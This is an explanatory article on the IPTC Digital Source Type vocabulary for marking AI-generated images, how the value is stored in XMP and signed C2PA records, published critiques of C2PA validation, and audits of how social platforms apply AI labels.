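# The IPTC Digital Source Type vocabulary and the labeling of AI-generated images

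## What the Digital Source Type vocabulary is and what its terms mean

The Digital Source Type vocabulary is a list of standard terms for how an image or other media file was created. It has different terms for images captured by a camera, scanned from film, drawn by a person, or generated by an AI model. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry, maintains the list. The term trainedAlgorithmicMedia marks media created by generative AI. Image generators and editing programs can write this term into the files they produce, and search engines and social platforms can read it and tell users that AI made the image.

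The IPTC, founded in 1965, is a not-for-profit membership organisation based in London. Its members include news agencies, publishers and the companies that sell them software. Since 1979 it has defined standards for metadata, which is information about a file stored inside the file itself. An image file has headers, separate from the pixels, that can hold the photographer's name, a caption or a copyright notice. Copying the file also copies these headers. Adobe Photoshop adopted a set of the IPTC's fields in the early 1990s, and they became the usual way for professional photographers to attach such details.

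Some of these fields take free text, so a caption can contain whatever the photographer types. Others accept only values from a fixed list, which is called a controlled vocabulary when one body maintains it. With a controlled vocabulary, a program only has to look for one string. With free text, it would need a list of every variant in advance, including phrases such as "AI-generated", "synthetic image" and "made with DALL-E", which a picture editor can see mean much the same thing.

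Each term in the Digital Source Type vocabulary has a name for people to read, such as "Created using Generative AI", and an identifier for machines. The identifier is a URI (a string in the form of a web address) ending in a short code such as trainedAlgorithmicMedia. The value in the Digital Source Type field should be the identifier, not the name. Software can store it as plain text in a format called XMP or inside a signed record that follows the C2PA specification.

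An AI label, unlike the source-type value, is a notice that a platform shows to its users. The platform decides whether to show one and how to word it. An image can carry the source-type value and still appear without a label on a site that doesn't read the value. A platform can also label an image that carries no value, for instance because the person posting it said that AI made it.

The Digital Source Type value describes an image's provenance, meaning where the file came from and what has happened to it since. It doesn't indicate whether the image is truthful. For example, a staged photograph of an event that never took place is still a digital capture, and an image generator can produce an accurate diagram of the human heart.

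### From scanned film to generative AI

When the IPTC added the field to its photo standard in 2008, it mainly wanted to record how a picture had got into a computer. The official list, the IPTC's *Digital Source Type* (2024), gives a creation date for every term, and five terms date from 2008. One was for direct capture by a digital camera, and three were for scans from a negative, a transparency (slide film) or a print. The fifth, softwareImage, covered any image that came from software, so a fractal, a company logo and a frame of computer animation would all have had the same value.

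The IPTC's Video Metadata Working Group examined "synthetic media", its name for media that a computer creates partly or wholly, and the IPTC published a proposal for a longer list of terms. The group wanted to distinguish an unmodified recording from a collage, and the output of software trained on sample images from the output of a pure algorithm. In June 2022, the IPTC added nine terms, including trainedAlgorithmicMedia, and retired softwareImage because, it later explained, the term was too generic.

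In its 2022 proposal, IPTC also explained why the list has no term "deepfake": "We are only describing the way a media object has been created." It declined to make any statement about the intent of the user or the machine. A deepfake video and a harmless picture of a robot in a garden both get trainedAlgorithmicMedia. Leaving out intent seems the right choice for a field that software fills in automatically, because an image generator can record that it generated an image but cannot reliably detect whether the user plans a joke or a fraud. As a result, the value cannot help anyone tell the two apart.

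In July 2023, IPTC added the term compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia for existing pictures altered with image generators, either by filling in an area inside the frame (inpainting) or by extending the scene beyond its edges (outpainting). The list already had compositeSynthetic, for mixtures with a synthetic part, but IPTC's *New Digital Source Type term added to support inpainting outpainting* describes it as not specific enough for these operations. The announcement includes an example from OpenAI, in which DALL·E added a room around Vermeer's *Girl with a Pearl Earring*.

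The largest revision since then came in September 2024, with advice from Google, Adobe, C2PA and the Partnership on AI, among others. IPTC added five terms, retired two and renamed eight. Modern phones merge several frames into one photograph without any action by the photographer, so computationalCapture now covers such pictures. Screenshots also got their own term. IPTC replaced minorHumanEdits with humanEdits because people disagree about which edits are minor, and digitalArt with digitalCreation to avoid having to define art. The last changes, on 23 October 2024, were to the entries for trainedAlgorithmicMedia and algorithmicallyEnhanced.

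On 7 September 2026 the list had 17 active terms and 3 retired ones, and no entry was dated later than that October. Two events since then could have changed it. In October 2026 the IPTC released its third-quarter update to the NewsCodes, the family of vocabularies that includes this one, and soon afterwards it replaced the server that publishes them, which had been running since 2014. The notices on the IPTC's news page mention no change to the source-type terms, but they are too brief to rule one out.

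### Why the identifiers stay fixed

The IPTC kept the identifiers of all eight renamed terms, citing backwards compatibility. A program that looks for AI-generated images compares the string in the file with the strings it knows. If the IPTC had changed the identifier trainedAlgorithmicMedia in 2024, older programs would have missed files labeled with the new string, and programs that knew only the new string would have missed older files. Changing a term's name carries no such risk. The IPTC's own user guide still gives digitalCapture its former name, "Original digital capture sampled from real life", without breaking any software.

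According to the IPTC's *Machine-readable versions of NewsCodes*, the identifier is also an address that a program or a person can open to retrieve the data for that term. Retired terms stay on the list, each with a retirement date and a note on what to use instead, so that someone who finds softwareImage in a file from 2010 can still look it up.

The arrangement works less well when a definition changes along with the name. The IPTC's *NewsCodes Concept* (2023) defined compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia as "the compositing of trained algorithmic media with some other media". Since September 2024 its name has been "Edited using Generative AI", and its definition describes an edit to a picture, without mentioning compositing. A file from late 2023 and a file from today carry the same string, so a reader can't tell from the string which definition applied. The string also still begins with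 "composite", which is likely to mislead a developer who doesn't read the definition.

The dates on the list do not record every change of this kind. After the 2022 expansion, IPTC still called compositeSynthetic "Composite with synthetic elements". The current name, "Composite including generative AI elements", is narrower, but the entry shows no modification since June 2022.

### The current terms

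The table below sorts the terms into five groups according to what happened to the image. The IPTC itself does not group them, but most of the examples come from its guidance. The terms also apply to video, audio and, in many cases, text.

| Group | Identifier ends in | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captured | digitalCapture | Digital capture sampled from real life | Photo from a digital camera or phone |
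| Captured | computationalCapture | Multi-frame computational capture sampled from real life | HDR photo from a phone |
| Captured | screenCapture | Screen capture | Screenshot |
| Captured | virtualRecording | Virtual event recording | Picture of a Zoom meeting or a virtual reality scene |
| Digitised | negativeFilm | Digitised from a transparent negative | Scan of a film negative |
| Digitised | positiveFilm | Digitised from a transparent positive | Scan of a slide |
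| Digitised | print | Digitised from a non-transparent medium | Scan of a paper print |
| Edited | humanEdits | Human-edited media | Retouched magazine photo |
| Edited | algorithmicallyEnhanced | Algorithmically-altered media | Photo after noise reduction |
| Edited | compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | Edited using Generative AI | Photo altered with Generative Fill |
| Generated or drawn | digitalCreation | Digital creation | Cartoon drawn on a tablet |
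| Generated or drawn | dataDrivenMedia | Data-driven media | Infographic |
| Generated or drawn | algorithmicMedia | Pure algorithmic media | Mandelbrot set |
| Generated or drawn | trainedAlgorithmicMedia | Created using Generative AI | Image from a text prompt |
| Composite | compositeCapture | Composite of captured elements | Montage of several photos |
| Composite | compositeSynthetic | Composite including generative AI elements | Montage with one AI-generated part |
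| Composite | composite | Composite of elements | Collage of images of unknown origin |

The IPTC defines trainedAlgorithmicMedia as "digital media created algorithmically using an Artificial Intelligence model trained on captured content". The term's name makes it fairly clear that the IPTC means to include media from a model whose training images all came from another model, although "trained on captured content", read literally, would exclude it.

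The definition of compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia is "augmentation, correction or enhancement using a Generative AI model", with inpainting and outpainting as examples. The term compositeSynthetic requires several elements, "at least one of which is Generative AI". The term composite covers several elements that "may or may not be generative AI", so it suits someone who doesn't know whether AI was used. A virtualRecording is a live recording of a virtual event "based on Generative AI and/or captured elements". It can describe both an ordinary video call and a wholly generated scene, so the term doesn't show whether AI was used.

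Several neighbouring terms exclude generative AI. Both humanEdits and digitalCreation require "non-generative tools", and computationalCapture allows AI to be used in merging frames only if it is non-generative. An algorithmicMedia image is made by an algorithm that is not based on training data, such as a mathematical formula. By contrast, the definition of algorithmicallyEnhanced does not specify the kind of algorithm. It covers "modification or correction by algorithm without changing the main content of the media", which a human must have initiated or configured.

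### Seven images

The table tests the definitions on seven ordinary images. The middle column gives the term that fits best, and the right-hand column lists any others that a reasonable person could defend.

| Image | Best term | Also defensible |
|---|---|---|
| HDR photo from a phone | computationalCapture | digitalCapture |
| Photo after a denoise filter | algorithmicallyEnhanced | compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia, if the filter is generative |
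| Photo with one area filled by AI | compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | compositeSynthetic |
| Poster joining a photo to a generated figure | compositeSynthetic | composite, compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia |
| Image made from a prompt | trainedAlgorithmicMedia | |
| Fractal drawn from a formula | algorithmicMedia | |
| Screenshot of the prompt-made image | screenCapture | trainedAlgorithmicMedia |

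The prompt-made image and the fractal, which softwareImage used to group together, are easy to classify. A high dynamic range (HDR) photo combines several frames to keep detail in both the bright and the dark parts. Two terms could apply to it, but confusing them does little harm because both describe a camera recording something real.

The denoised photo is harder to classify. The IPTC uses Google Photos' denoise feature as its example for algorithmicallyEnhanced and adds that the feature "may or may not use Generative AI". So a photo edited with a generative model can still be algorithmicallyEnhanced, as long as its main content stays the same. But removing noise with a generative model also fits the plain wording of the list's definition of compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia, which covers enhancement using a generative AI model. Two careful developers could therefore ship the same filter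 with different values, and only compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia would point a platform towards an AI label.

More than one composite term fits the poster. It combines a photograph with a generated figure, so compositeSynthetic applies. The plain composite also applies, because it covers mixtures of any kind, but it doesn't record that the figure was generated. The 2023 definition of compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia would also have described the poster almost exactly. Under the current wording, the choice can depend on how the designer adds the figure. If the designer generates it separately and pastes it in, the poster is a composite. If the designer selects an empty patch of the photograph and has an AI tool fill it with a figure, the result is an edit. The two posters could look identical, and a viewer would probably regard them as the same thing, but they could correctly carry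 different values because the vocabulary describes only how media are made.

The IPTC's guidance still gives films with computer-generated backgrounds and screen recordings of *Pokémon Go* as examples of compositeSynthetic. Both fit when the term covered "synthetic" elements in general, but neither needs generative AI. A filmmaker who follows these examples can therefore choose a value that is now defined as involving AI, even if the film used none.

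No term records how much of a picture changed. If a photographer uses an AI tool to remove a power line from a landscape and a forger uses one to add soldiers to a street, both images get the value compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia. Photographers have complained about AI labels on real photographs, and part of the difficulty is that platforms can't tell from this value how extensive the edit was. The 2022 list indicated degree by using the word "minor" in its definitions of both human and algorithmic edits, but the IPTC removed the word from the current terms.

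The phrase about "main content" in algorithmicallyEnhanced also requires judgement. In October 2025, the IPTC approved four more fields for AI images, which record the system, its version, the prompt and the person who wrote it, but not the extent of an edit. NewsML-G2, the IPTC's XML format for exchanging news, allows somewhat more detail. The IPTC explained that publishers can use it to attach a source type to one part of an item, such as the AI-generated shots in a video that also has camera footage.

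The screenshot is the most awkward of the seven because its label can mislead even when nobody makes a mistake. Someone opens the prompt-made image on a phone and takes a screenshot, and the phone writes screenCapture into the new file. The value is correct, because the IPTC defines the term as "a capture of the contents of the screen". But the picture is the same, and the new value doesn't show that AI generated it. The phone may well be unable to detect that. Other terms allow the same problem with paper or film. For example, a person who prints the image and scans the print can truthfully choose print. In each case the value describes the latest step in the picture's history, and the term for the earlier step is lost.

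## How the value is stored in a file: open metadata and signed C2PA records

Software can store the source-type value in two places. One is an ordinary metadata field, which anyone can read or change. The other is a C2PA manifest, a signed record that software attaches to the file. Both use the IPTC's identifiers, so the same string can appear in either place or both.

### The open field

The open field uses XMP (Extensible Metadata Platform), a text format that Adobe created in 2001 and that is now an ISO standard. Other bodies define the fields stored in XMP. The IPTC put Digital Source Type in its Extension schema, a group of newer fields that exist only in XMP. A program that reads only the IPTC's older format, from 1991, can find the caption and the photographer's name but not the source type.

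To mark an image as AI-generated, software writes this field and value:

`Iptc4xmpExt:DigitalSourceType = http://cv.iptc.org/newscodes/digitalsourcetype/trainedAlgorithmicMedia`

The prefix Iptc4xmpExt shows that the field belongs to the Extension schema. In a JPEG, the XMP text is stored in one of the file's headers, so writing the value doesn't alter the picture. Some camera raw formats can't hold embedded metadata, so software can save the XMP in a separate "sidecar" file instead.

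To read the value, a program opens the header, finds the field and matches the identifier. The IPTC's identifiers begin with "http", but one code example in C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) begins with "https". A program that checks for an exact match with only one form would miss the other, so it is safer to accept both.

Version 2025.1 of the IPTC's photo standard added four AI fields that accompany the source type. They record the AI system, its version, the prompt and the prompt's writer. In the IPTC's sample image of a robot drawing in a garden, the metadata gives the system as "Bing Image Creator/MAI-Image-1" and includes the prompt. The Creator field is blank. The IPTC advises this because many countries tie that field to ownership of the image, and early legal decisions have not treated AI images as creative works. The person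 who wrote the prompt is named in the prompt-writer field instead, with a note that this person is not the image's creator. The four AI fields take free text, so they are more useful to a picture archive than to a platform.

The vocabulary also serves the IPTC's video and news formats and schema.org, a shared vocabulary for describing web pages to search engines.

### The signed record

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Its specification sets out how software can attach manifests, known publicly as Content Credentials, to images, videos and documents. One of the specification's main design goals is to prefer existing standards over new ones (C2PA, 2025), and using the IPTC's terms instead of a full new list fits that goal.

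When an image generator that uses C2PA makes a picture from a prompt, it writes a set of statements about the file, called assertions. One assertion lists the actions performed on the file, and for a new image the first action is c2pa.created. Its digitalSourceType field holds the same identifier that would go into XMP. The action also records the time and the name of the software.

Another assertion contains a hash of the file. A hash is a short string calculated from the file's bytes, and changing even one byte produces a different string. The generator puts references to all the assertions into a claim and signs the claim with a private key. The manifest usually goes into the image file, although software can also store it separately.

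A program called a validator checks the manifest by testing the signature and the certificate behind it. It also recalculates the hash and compares it with the recorded one. The two hashes won't match if someone has repainted part of the picture since the signing. If the source type inside the manifest has been changed, the assertion will no longer match the signed claim.

### When the value is mandatory

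C2PA's first specification, from December 2021, had no source-type field for actions. According to the version history in C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), version 2.3 of the specification, C2PA added the field in October 2022, four months after the IPTC added trainedAlgorithmicMedia to its list. Since version 2.1, from September 2024, every standard manifest has had to include either a c2pa.created action, for a new file, or a c2pa.opened action, for an existing file being edited.

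Version 2.2 of C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification (May 2025) requires a source type with c2pa.created but not with c2pa.opened. The July 2026 white paper, based on the current version 2.4, keeps this requirement for new AI images. It adds that when someone alters an existing file with generative AI, at least one later action or one of the source files listed in the manifest must have a source type. The white paper is guidance, so the specification takes precedence where they differ.

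The C2PA documents agree that an image straight from a generator needs a source type, but the rule is less clear for other files. Version 2.2 of the specification applies it to "all assets", yet one of its examples describes a poster that starts from a template and has a c2pa.created action with no source type. C2PA's implementation guidance calls for the value only when the creation process includes content.

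C2PA accepts any IPTC term in this field and defines two values of its own. `empty` is for a file that starts with nothing in it, such as a blank canvas. `trainedAlgorithmicData` is for AI output that isn't media, such as a spreadsheet. Neither is on the IPTC's list, so a program that reads C2PA manifests has to handle both sets.

A manifest can also hold a signed copy of other IPTC metadata, such as a credit line, but the method has changed. Early versions of the C2PA specification had a separate assertion for IPTC fields. Version 1.4, in November 2023, added a general one, c2pa.metadata, which also covers XMP and the Exif data that cameras write. Two months later, version 2.0 removed the separate IPTC assertion and restricted c2pa.metadata to a fixed set of schemas and values. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Metadata Assertion* (2024) defines an alternative without this restriction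 for publishers who want to sign other fields. These changes did not affect the source type, which has been stored on the action since 2022.

### One photograph in both systems

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a landscape with a camera that writes both kinds of record, then uses an AI tool in an editing program to replace a tree with generated background.

| Step | Value in XMP | Record in C2PA |
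|---|---|---|
| Camera takes the photo | digitalCapture | Camera's manifest: c2pa.created with digitalCapture |
| Editing program opens it | digitalCapture | New manifest: c2pa.opened, with a link to the camera's manifest |
| AI tool removes the tree | compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | Same new manifest: c2pa.edited with compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia |

The XMP field ends up with one value, which is correct but no longer shows that the picture began in a camera. A hand-drawn cartoon altered with the same AI tool would have the same value.

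The C2PA version keeps both steps. C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) points out that a single file can therefore separate a human-made original from a later AI edit. The manifest can also record where the edit was. The white paper has an example much like this one, in which the c2pa.edited action includes a rectangle of 415 by 390 pixels and a note that a tree used to be there. A website could draw that rectangle over the photo to show viewers whether the AI tool changed a corner of the sky or most of the street. This supplies some of the information that the IPTC's terms leave out, but the coordinates are optional, and some editing tools can't produce them.

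Version 2.4 of the C2PA specification also lets software attach an AI disclosure containing the type of model and, optionally, the model's name and the level of human oversight. A manifest can also store the prompt and any reference images, much as the IPTC's new fields can. C2PA warns that prompts may contain personal information and says software should get the writer's consent before embedding them.

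The extra detail in a manifest makes it harder to read correctly. In XMP, the value describes the whole file, but in a manifest it can describe a single action. In one of the white paper's examples, someone enhances an existing picture with AI, and the c2pa.enhanced action has the value trainedAlgorithmicMedia, although the same paper reserves that term for files made entirely by a model. A platform that searched the manifest for that string and ignored the action could label a real photograph as AI-generated.

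The white paper recommends adding a new manifest with the value humanEdits when a person retouches an AI image by hand. The record that a model made the picture is then in the earlier manifest, so a platform that reads only the newest one will miss it.

Even a program that reads the whole chain cannot check all of it against the picture. Only the newest manifest has a hash that a validator can compare with the current file, because the edited photo no longer contains the original pixels. For the earlier step, the viewer has to rely partly on the editing program to have linked the right original. The list of actions may also be incomplete. Unless the software declares that it recorded every action, a manifest that lists no AI action doesn't rule out the use of AI.

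Many cameras don't write manifests. The chain then starts with the editing program, which can declare a source type for the original photo. That declaration comes from the editing program's signer, not from the camera.

### What each record proves

Anyone with a metadata editor can add, change or delete the open field, which does not record who set its value. Photoshop and Lightroom can edit IPTC metadata, as can ExifTool, a free program that can process many images at once from a script. Someone can therefore write trainedAlgorithmicMedia into a real photograph to discredit it, or digitalCapture into an AI image to pass it off as a photograph.

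The open field is poor evidence in a dispute, but it works reasonably well as a notice from a cooperative source. A company that marks its own generator's output usually has little reason to lie, and many people who share images never open a metadata editor.

A signature exposes later changes to the data that it and the hash cover, and it identifies the signer. The signer is usually not the photographer. Since version 2.0, C2PA's list of trusted certificates has been for hardware and software, so a valid signature might show that a particular company's camera or program made the record. A manifest may also include assertions that the software gathered from elsewhere, but C2PA attributes only the "created" assertions to the signer, as the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions* explains.

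A signed statement can still be false. If a program labels a generated image digitalCapture and signs it, the file will pass validation. Under C2PA's guiding principles, the specifications should cover only whether provenance data is correctly formed, belongs to the file and is free from tampering, not whether it is "good" or "bad".

### The critique of April 2026

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, April 2026) argues that C2PA doesn't deliver even this much. The group, from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, with co-authors from the security firm Hacker Factor and the US National Security Agency, analysed versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the specification and tested several validators. They concluded that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism, legal evidence or other high-stakes uses.

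Golaszewski and colleagues' most relevant example for source types involves a Nikon Z6 III. Adam Horshack showed how to make the camera sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's validator still reported the signature as valid, while another validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation. The specification makes checking for revoked certificates optional for privacy reasons, so a compliant validator can accept a signature from a compromised key. The researchers also found validators that disagreed about whether the same image was AI-generated.

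The hash also doesn't have to cover the whole file. Since version 2.2, the specification has explicitly allowed it to exclude the ordinary metadata sections. The researchers changed the GPS location in a photo from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, and the validator they used displayed the false location without detecting the change. An XMP source type in an excluded section would be equally easy to alter. The source type inside the manifest is better protected because the signed claim covers it.

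The group also replaced a signed image's timestamp without being detected. An image from an Arizona government pilot passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. These problems matter less for the source type, but an expired certificate can make a truthful record impossible to verify.

C2PA published its white paper three months after the critique. In it, the coalition calls the records "tamper-evident" and "verifiable" and explains how to write them. It doesn't really answer the critique, because it doesn't discuss revoked certificates, replaced timestamps or validators that give conflicting results. In announcing the paper, the coalition even called Content Credentials a "dependable foundation for establishing authenticity". Golaszewski and colleagues object to this kind of wording because provenance data can't show that a picture represents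 real events. They acknowledge that version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro include some of their suggestions, but say that version 2.4 addresses none of their concerns.

The critique weakens some source-type values more than others. Forging a signed record that an image came from AI is of little use to a deceiver, except to discredit a real photo. A forged record that an AI image came from a camera is much more useful, and in the Nikon case someone has already made a camera sign one. For now, a signed trainedAlgorithmicMedia from a known generator seems fairly good evidence, while a signed digitalCapture deserves more caution.

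### Using both

The IPTC recommends that all AI image generators write the value in both the open metadata and a signed C2PA record, because companies and platforms differ in which one they write or read. An image with only one may go unlabelled on a site that reads only the other.

If a file stores the value in both XMP and a C2PA manifest, the two can conflict. An image might have digitalCapture in its XMP and trainedAlgorithmicMedia in a valid manifest from the generator that made it. The manifest is then the better evidence, because anyone could have edited the XMP value in seconds, and the signature would still pass if the hash leaves out the metadata section.

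## Which companies write the value and which platforms act on it

The IPTC advises image generators to write the value in both the open XMP field and a C2PA manifest, but Meta, OpenAI and Google each use only one. Meta AI writes it in the XMP field, while OpenAI and Google's Gemini write it in a C2PA manifest. The platforms that show AI labels also differ in which of the two they read.

### What the generators write

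A platform can handle files from two companies differently even when both companies use C2PA. OpenAI and Google follow different versions of the C2PA specification, as IPTC pointed out in 2026, and some platforms support only one of them. Meta is on C2PA's steering committee, but in March 2026 Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, found that images and videos from meta.ai did not seem to carry Content Credentials.

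In September 2026, *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues) reported a wider check of 17 files from ten AI tools. The Meta AI image had trainedAlgorithmicMedia in its open metadata but no C2PA manifest. Files from Adobe Firefly, OpenAI, Gemini, Runway, CapCut and Grok all had manifests that a public verification tool could read. The researchers did not record which source type each manifest contained, although C2PA requires a source type for a new AI image.

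The other three tools used neither system in a form the researchers could verify. Files from Kling AI and HappyHorse had a different metadata tag, "AIGC", and Luma's two files had only a visible watermark. A platform that checked only for the IPTC term would probably have missed all five files.

Google uses the open field too, but in other products. When someone removes an object from a photo with Magic Eraser on a Pixel phone, Google marks the edit with IPTC metadata. The IPTC also lists Apple among the companies that use Digital Source Type, but doesn't specify which Apple products write or read it. The September test included no files from Apple or from Midjourney, a popular image generator.

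### Google's search, photo and shopping services

Google Search shows source-type information in "About this image", a feature that gives background on a picture. Google Photos shows it too. A few weeks after the IPTC revised the vocabulary in September 2024, Google announced that Photos would display the information beside the file name, location and backup status. Both features help people who are already curious about a particular image, but people scrolling past it are less likely to see the information.

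Google has stricter rules for sellers who supply product data and images through its Merchant Center service. Since February 2024, it has told them: "Don't remove embedded metadata tags such as trainedAlgorithmicMedia". It also requires every AI-generated image to contain the tag. The rules apply to a product's main image, additional images and "lifestyle" images.

The rule makes the seller responsible for the value, whatever the image generator did. Read literally, it would require a shop that used Luma to add the tag itself, because Luma's files don't contain one. The rule is less clear for a shop that used OpenAI's generator. That shop's image has the right term in the C2PA manifest, but the rule refers to IPTC photo metadata and doesn't mention C2PA.

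### "Made with AI"

In February 2024 Meta pledged to label AI images on Facebook, Instagram and Threads when it found industry-standard signals in them, including those of the IPTC and C2PA. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*, the company began labeling a wider range of images, video and audio "Made with AI" that May. It added the label when it detected such signals or when the person posting said the content was AI-generated.

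Photographers soon objected because their own pictures, which they had edited with basic tools, were labeled "Made with AI". In *Meta Updates AI Label After Backlash*, Gamble attributes this to Meta's use of standards such as C2PA. It could happen even when the metadata was correct. An editing program that uses generative AI to repair a small part of a photo can correctly record compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia, but most people would take "Made with AI" to mean that there was never a photograph.

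Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which was less accusatory but gave viewers less information. Gamble complained that it still didn't show how someone had used AI. PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) reported a more useful change that Meta made in September 2024. Meta would move the notice to the post's menu for content that AI had only edited, and keep the visible label for content that AI had generated.

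The IPTC vocabulary can support this distinction because it has separate terms for generated and edited images. But no term records the extent of an edit, so the notice for even a seriously misleading edit would appear in the menu, where few people are likely to look.

### Indicator's two audits

Indicator tested how well platforms kept their promises to label AI content. Over three weeks in autumn 2025, it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labeled 169 of them, or about a third. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labeled videos from its own in-app tool but no other AI videos. Indicator also found that Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and said labeling would improve.

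In March 2026 Indicator repeated the audit with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labeled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled only 15 of 105 images and was the only platform whose rate had not improved since the first audit.

The IPTC's explanation is that the platforms read different records. LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI, which use C2PA, and nothing from Meta, which uses the open field. Pinterest recognised Meta's open value and OpenAI's manifests but could not interpret Google's more complex ones. If Indicator posted similar numbers of files from each company, this would explain why LinkedIn and Pinterest both scored 67%, because each could read files from two of the three companies.

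The explanation fits Instagram less well. The IPTC inferred that Instagram read the open field but not C2PA, because Instagram recognised some images from Meta AI. But Instagram missed others, so reading the field can't fully explain the results. Indicator found that the upload device also affected the results.

A missing label also doesn't prove that a platform failed to read the file. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe and helps lead C2PA, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. Meta may be an example. The Linux Foundation said in its 2024 announcement, *Meta Joins the C2PA Steering Committee*, that Meta had already used Content Credentials to inform its labels on AI images. By March 2026, Instagram either had stopped doing so or was reading the manifests without showing labels for them.

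### The upload test of September 2026

Rijsbosch and colleagues asked each AI tool for a "hyperrealistic" image or video of a person walking down the street. They checked the 17 resulting files with a metadata reader, the Content Credentials verification tool and two tools that detect watermarks or other signals from Google and OpenAI. On 21 September 2026 they uploaded all 17 files to Instagram, TikTok and X, and the eight videos to YouTube as well. They posted everything publicly from an empty account with standard settings and looked for automatic AI labels 24 hours later.

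The platforms labeled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. The table shows how many of each tool's files received a label.

| Tool | Signals found before upload | Instagram | TikTok | X | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | Open IPTC value | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | – |
| CapCut | C2PA, visible watermark | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Grok | C2PA | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
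| Gemini | C2PA, SynthID; visible watermark on the video | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Adobe Firefly | C2PA | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| HappyHorse | AIGC tag, visible watermark | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Kling AI | AIGC tag, visible watermark | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| Luma | Visible watermark only | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| OpenAI | C2PA; SynthID on the image | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
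| Runway | C2PA, SynthID | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | – |
| Total | | 14 of 17 | 10 of 17 | 7 of 17 | 5 of 8 |

SynthID is Google's invisible watermark, embedded in the image content. Gemini's files were the only ones that every platform labeled, but they carried both SynthID and a manifest, so the labels don't show which signal the platforms used.

The Meta AI image is the best test of the open field because the researchers found no other signal in it. Instagram and TikTok labeled it, but X did not. TikTok had failed to recognize images from Meta AI in March, so it may have started reading the IPTC value between then and this test. But TikTok's published policy mentions only its own AI effects and C2PA metadata.

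TikTok's use of C2PA is harder to explain. It joined the coalition's steering committee in July 2026, according to C2PA's announcement that month. Two months later it labeled Adobe's video but not Adobe's image, OpenAI's two files or Runway's image, though all five had readable manifests. Differences between versions of the specification might explain some of the missing labels, but Rijsbosch and colleagues did not test this.

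YouTube's labels also don't fully match the metadata. It labeled the Luma video, in which the researchers had found no machine-readable signal, but missed videos from OpenAI and Grok that had manifests. An internal detection system that YouTube introduced in May 2026 could explain the Luma label. The missed OpenAI video is more surprising, because YouTube had labeled everything from OpenAI in Indicator's March audit.

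### Did Instagram start reading C2PA?

Instagram went from the worst result in March to the best in September. The two tests used different tools and files, so the overall rates, 14% and 82%, aren't directly comparable. A narrower comparison uses five files in the September test that came from Meta, Google and OpenAI, all of which Instagram labeled. If Instagram had still been labeling one file in seven, as in March, the chance of it labeling all five would be about 1 in 17,000, assuming the results were independent. They weren't fully independent, since the researchers posted everything from one account within a short time, but luck is still an unlikely explanation.

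Meta says it looks for industry-standard indicators, which leaves unclear whether it reads C2PA. The September results suggest that Instagram now does. It labeled Grok's image and video and OpenAI's video, and the only kind of signal the researchers had found in any of them was a C2PA manifest.

Instagram may have labeled the Grok and OpenAI files using a classifier (a program that estimates from the content whether AI made an image) rather than their metadata. It also labeled one of Luma's images, which had a visible watermark but no machine-readable signal, so it must have some way of detecting AI images without metadata. Some Instagram posts carry the notice "Likely made with AI" in their description, which sounds like a classifier's output. Uploading two copies of the same image, one with its manifest and one without, would be a cleaner test of whether the label depends on the manifest.

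### What remained in the downloaded files

Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded their posts to check whether the signals were still present. They could download only videos from Instagram, only images from X, and everything from TikTok. For YouTube, they used the creator's own account tools.

Most of the original signals seemed to be gone, including those in the metadata. The exceptions were the signals that Google's and OpenAI's verification tools detect. Someone who saves an AI image from one platform and posts it on another may therefore upload a file without the source-type value, even if the first platform read the value and labeled the image.

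TikTok partly makes up for this. It consistently added its own signals to files it had labeled, in both the ordinary metadata and a C2PA record. YouTube did so for some videos. Another platform could read these new records, but they come from the platform that labeled the file, not the generator that made it.

### Labels on ordinary posts

The upload test gave the platforms favourable conditions, because the researchers left the signals in place. They also collected 10,722 public posts in late August 2026 and examined 500 of them by hand. Among posts found with keywords such as "war", "flood" and "trump", they identified 43 deepfakes. Only 14, or 33%, had a platform's AI label.

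That figure can't show how often the platforms ignored a source-type value, because nobody knows how many of the 43 files still had one when their creators uploaded them. Creators also applied some of the labels themselves. In the full collection, they applied about 40% of the AI labels on Instagram and TikTok, the two platforms where the researchers could tell who had applied a label.

A label can also be hard to find. Only 60% of the AI labels on Instagram were directly visible, compared with 82% on YouTube and 100% on TikTok and X. The rest were in the post's description, one or two clicks away.

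### Instagram's new penalty

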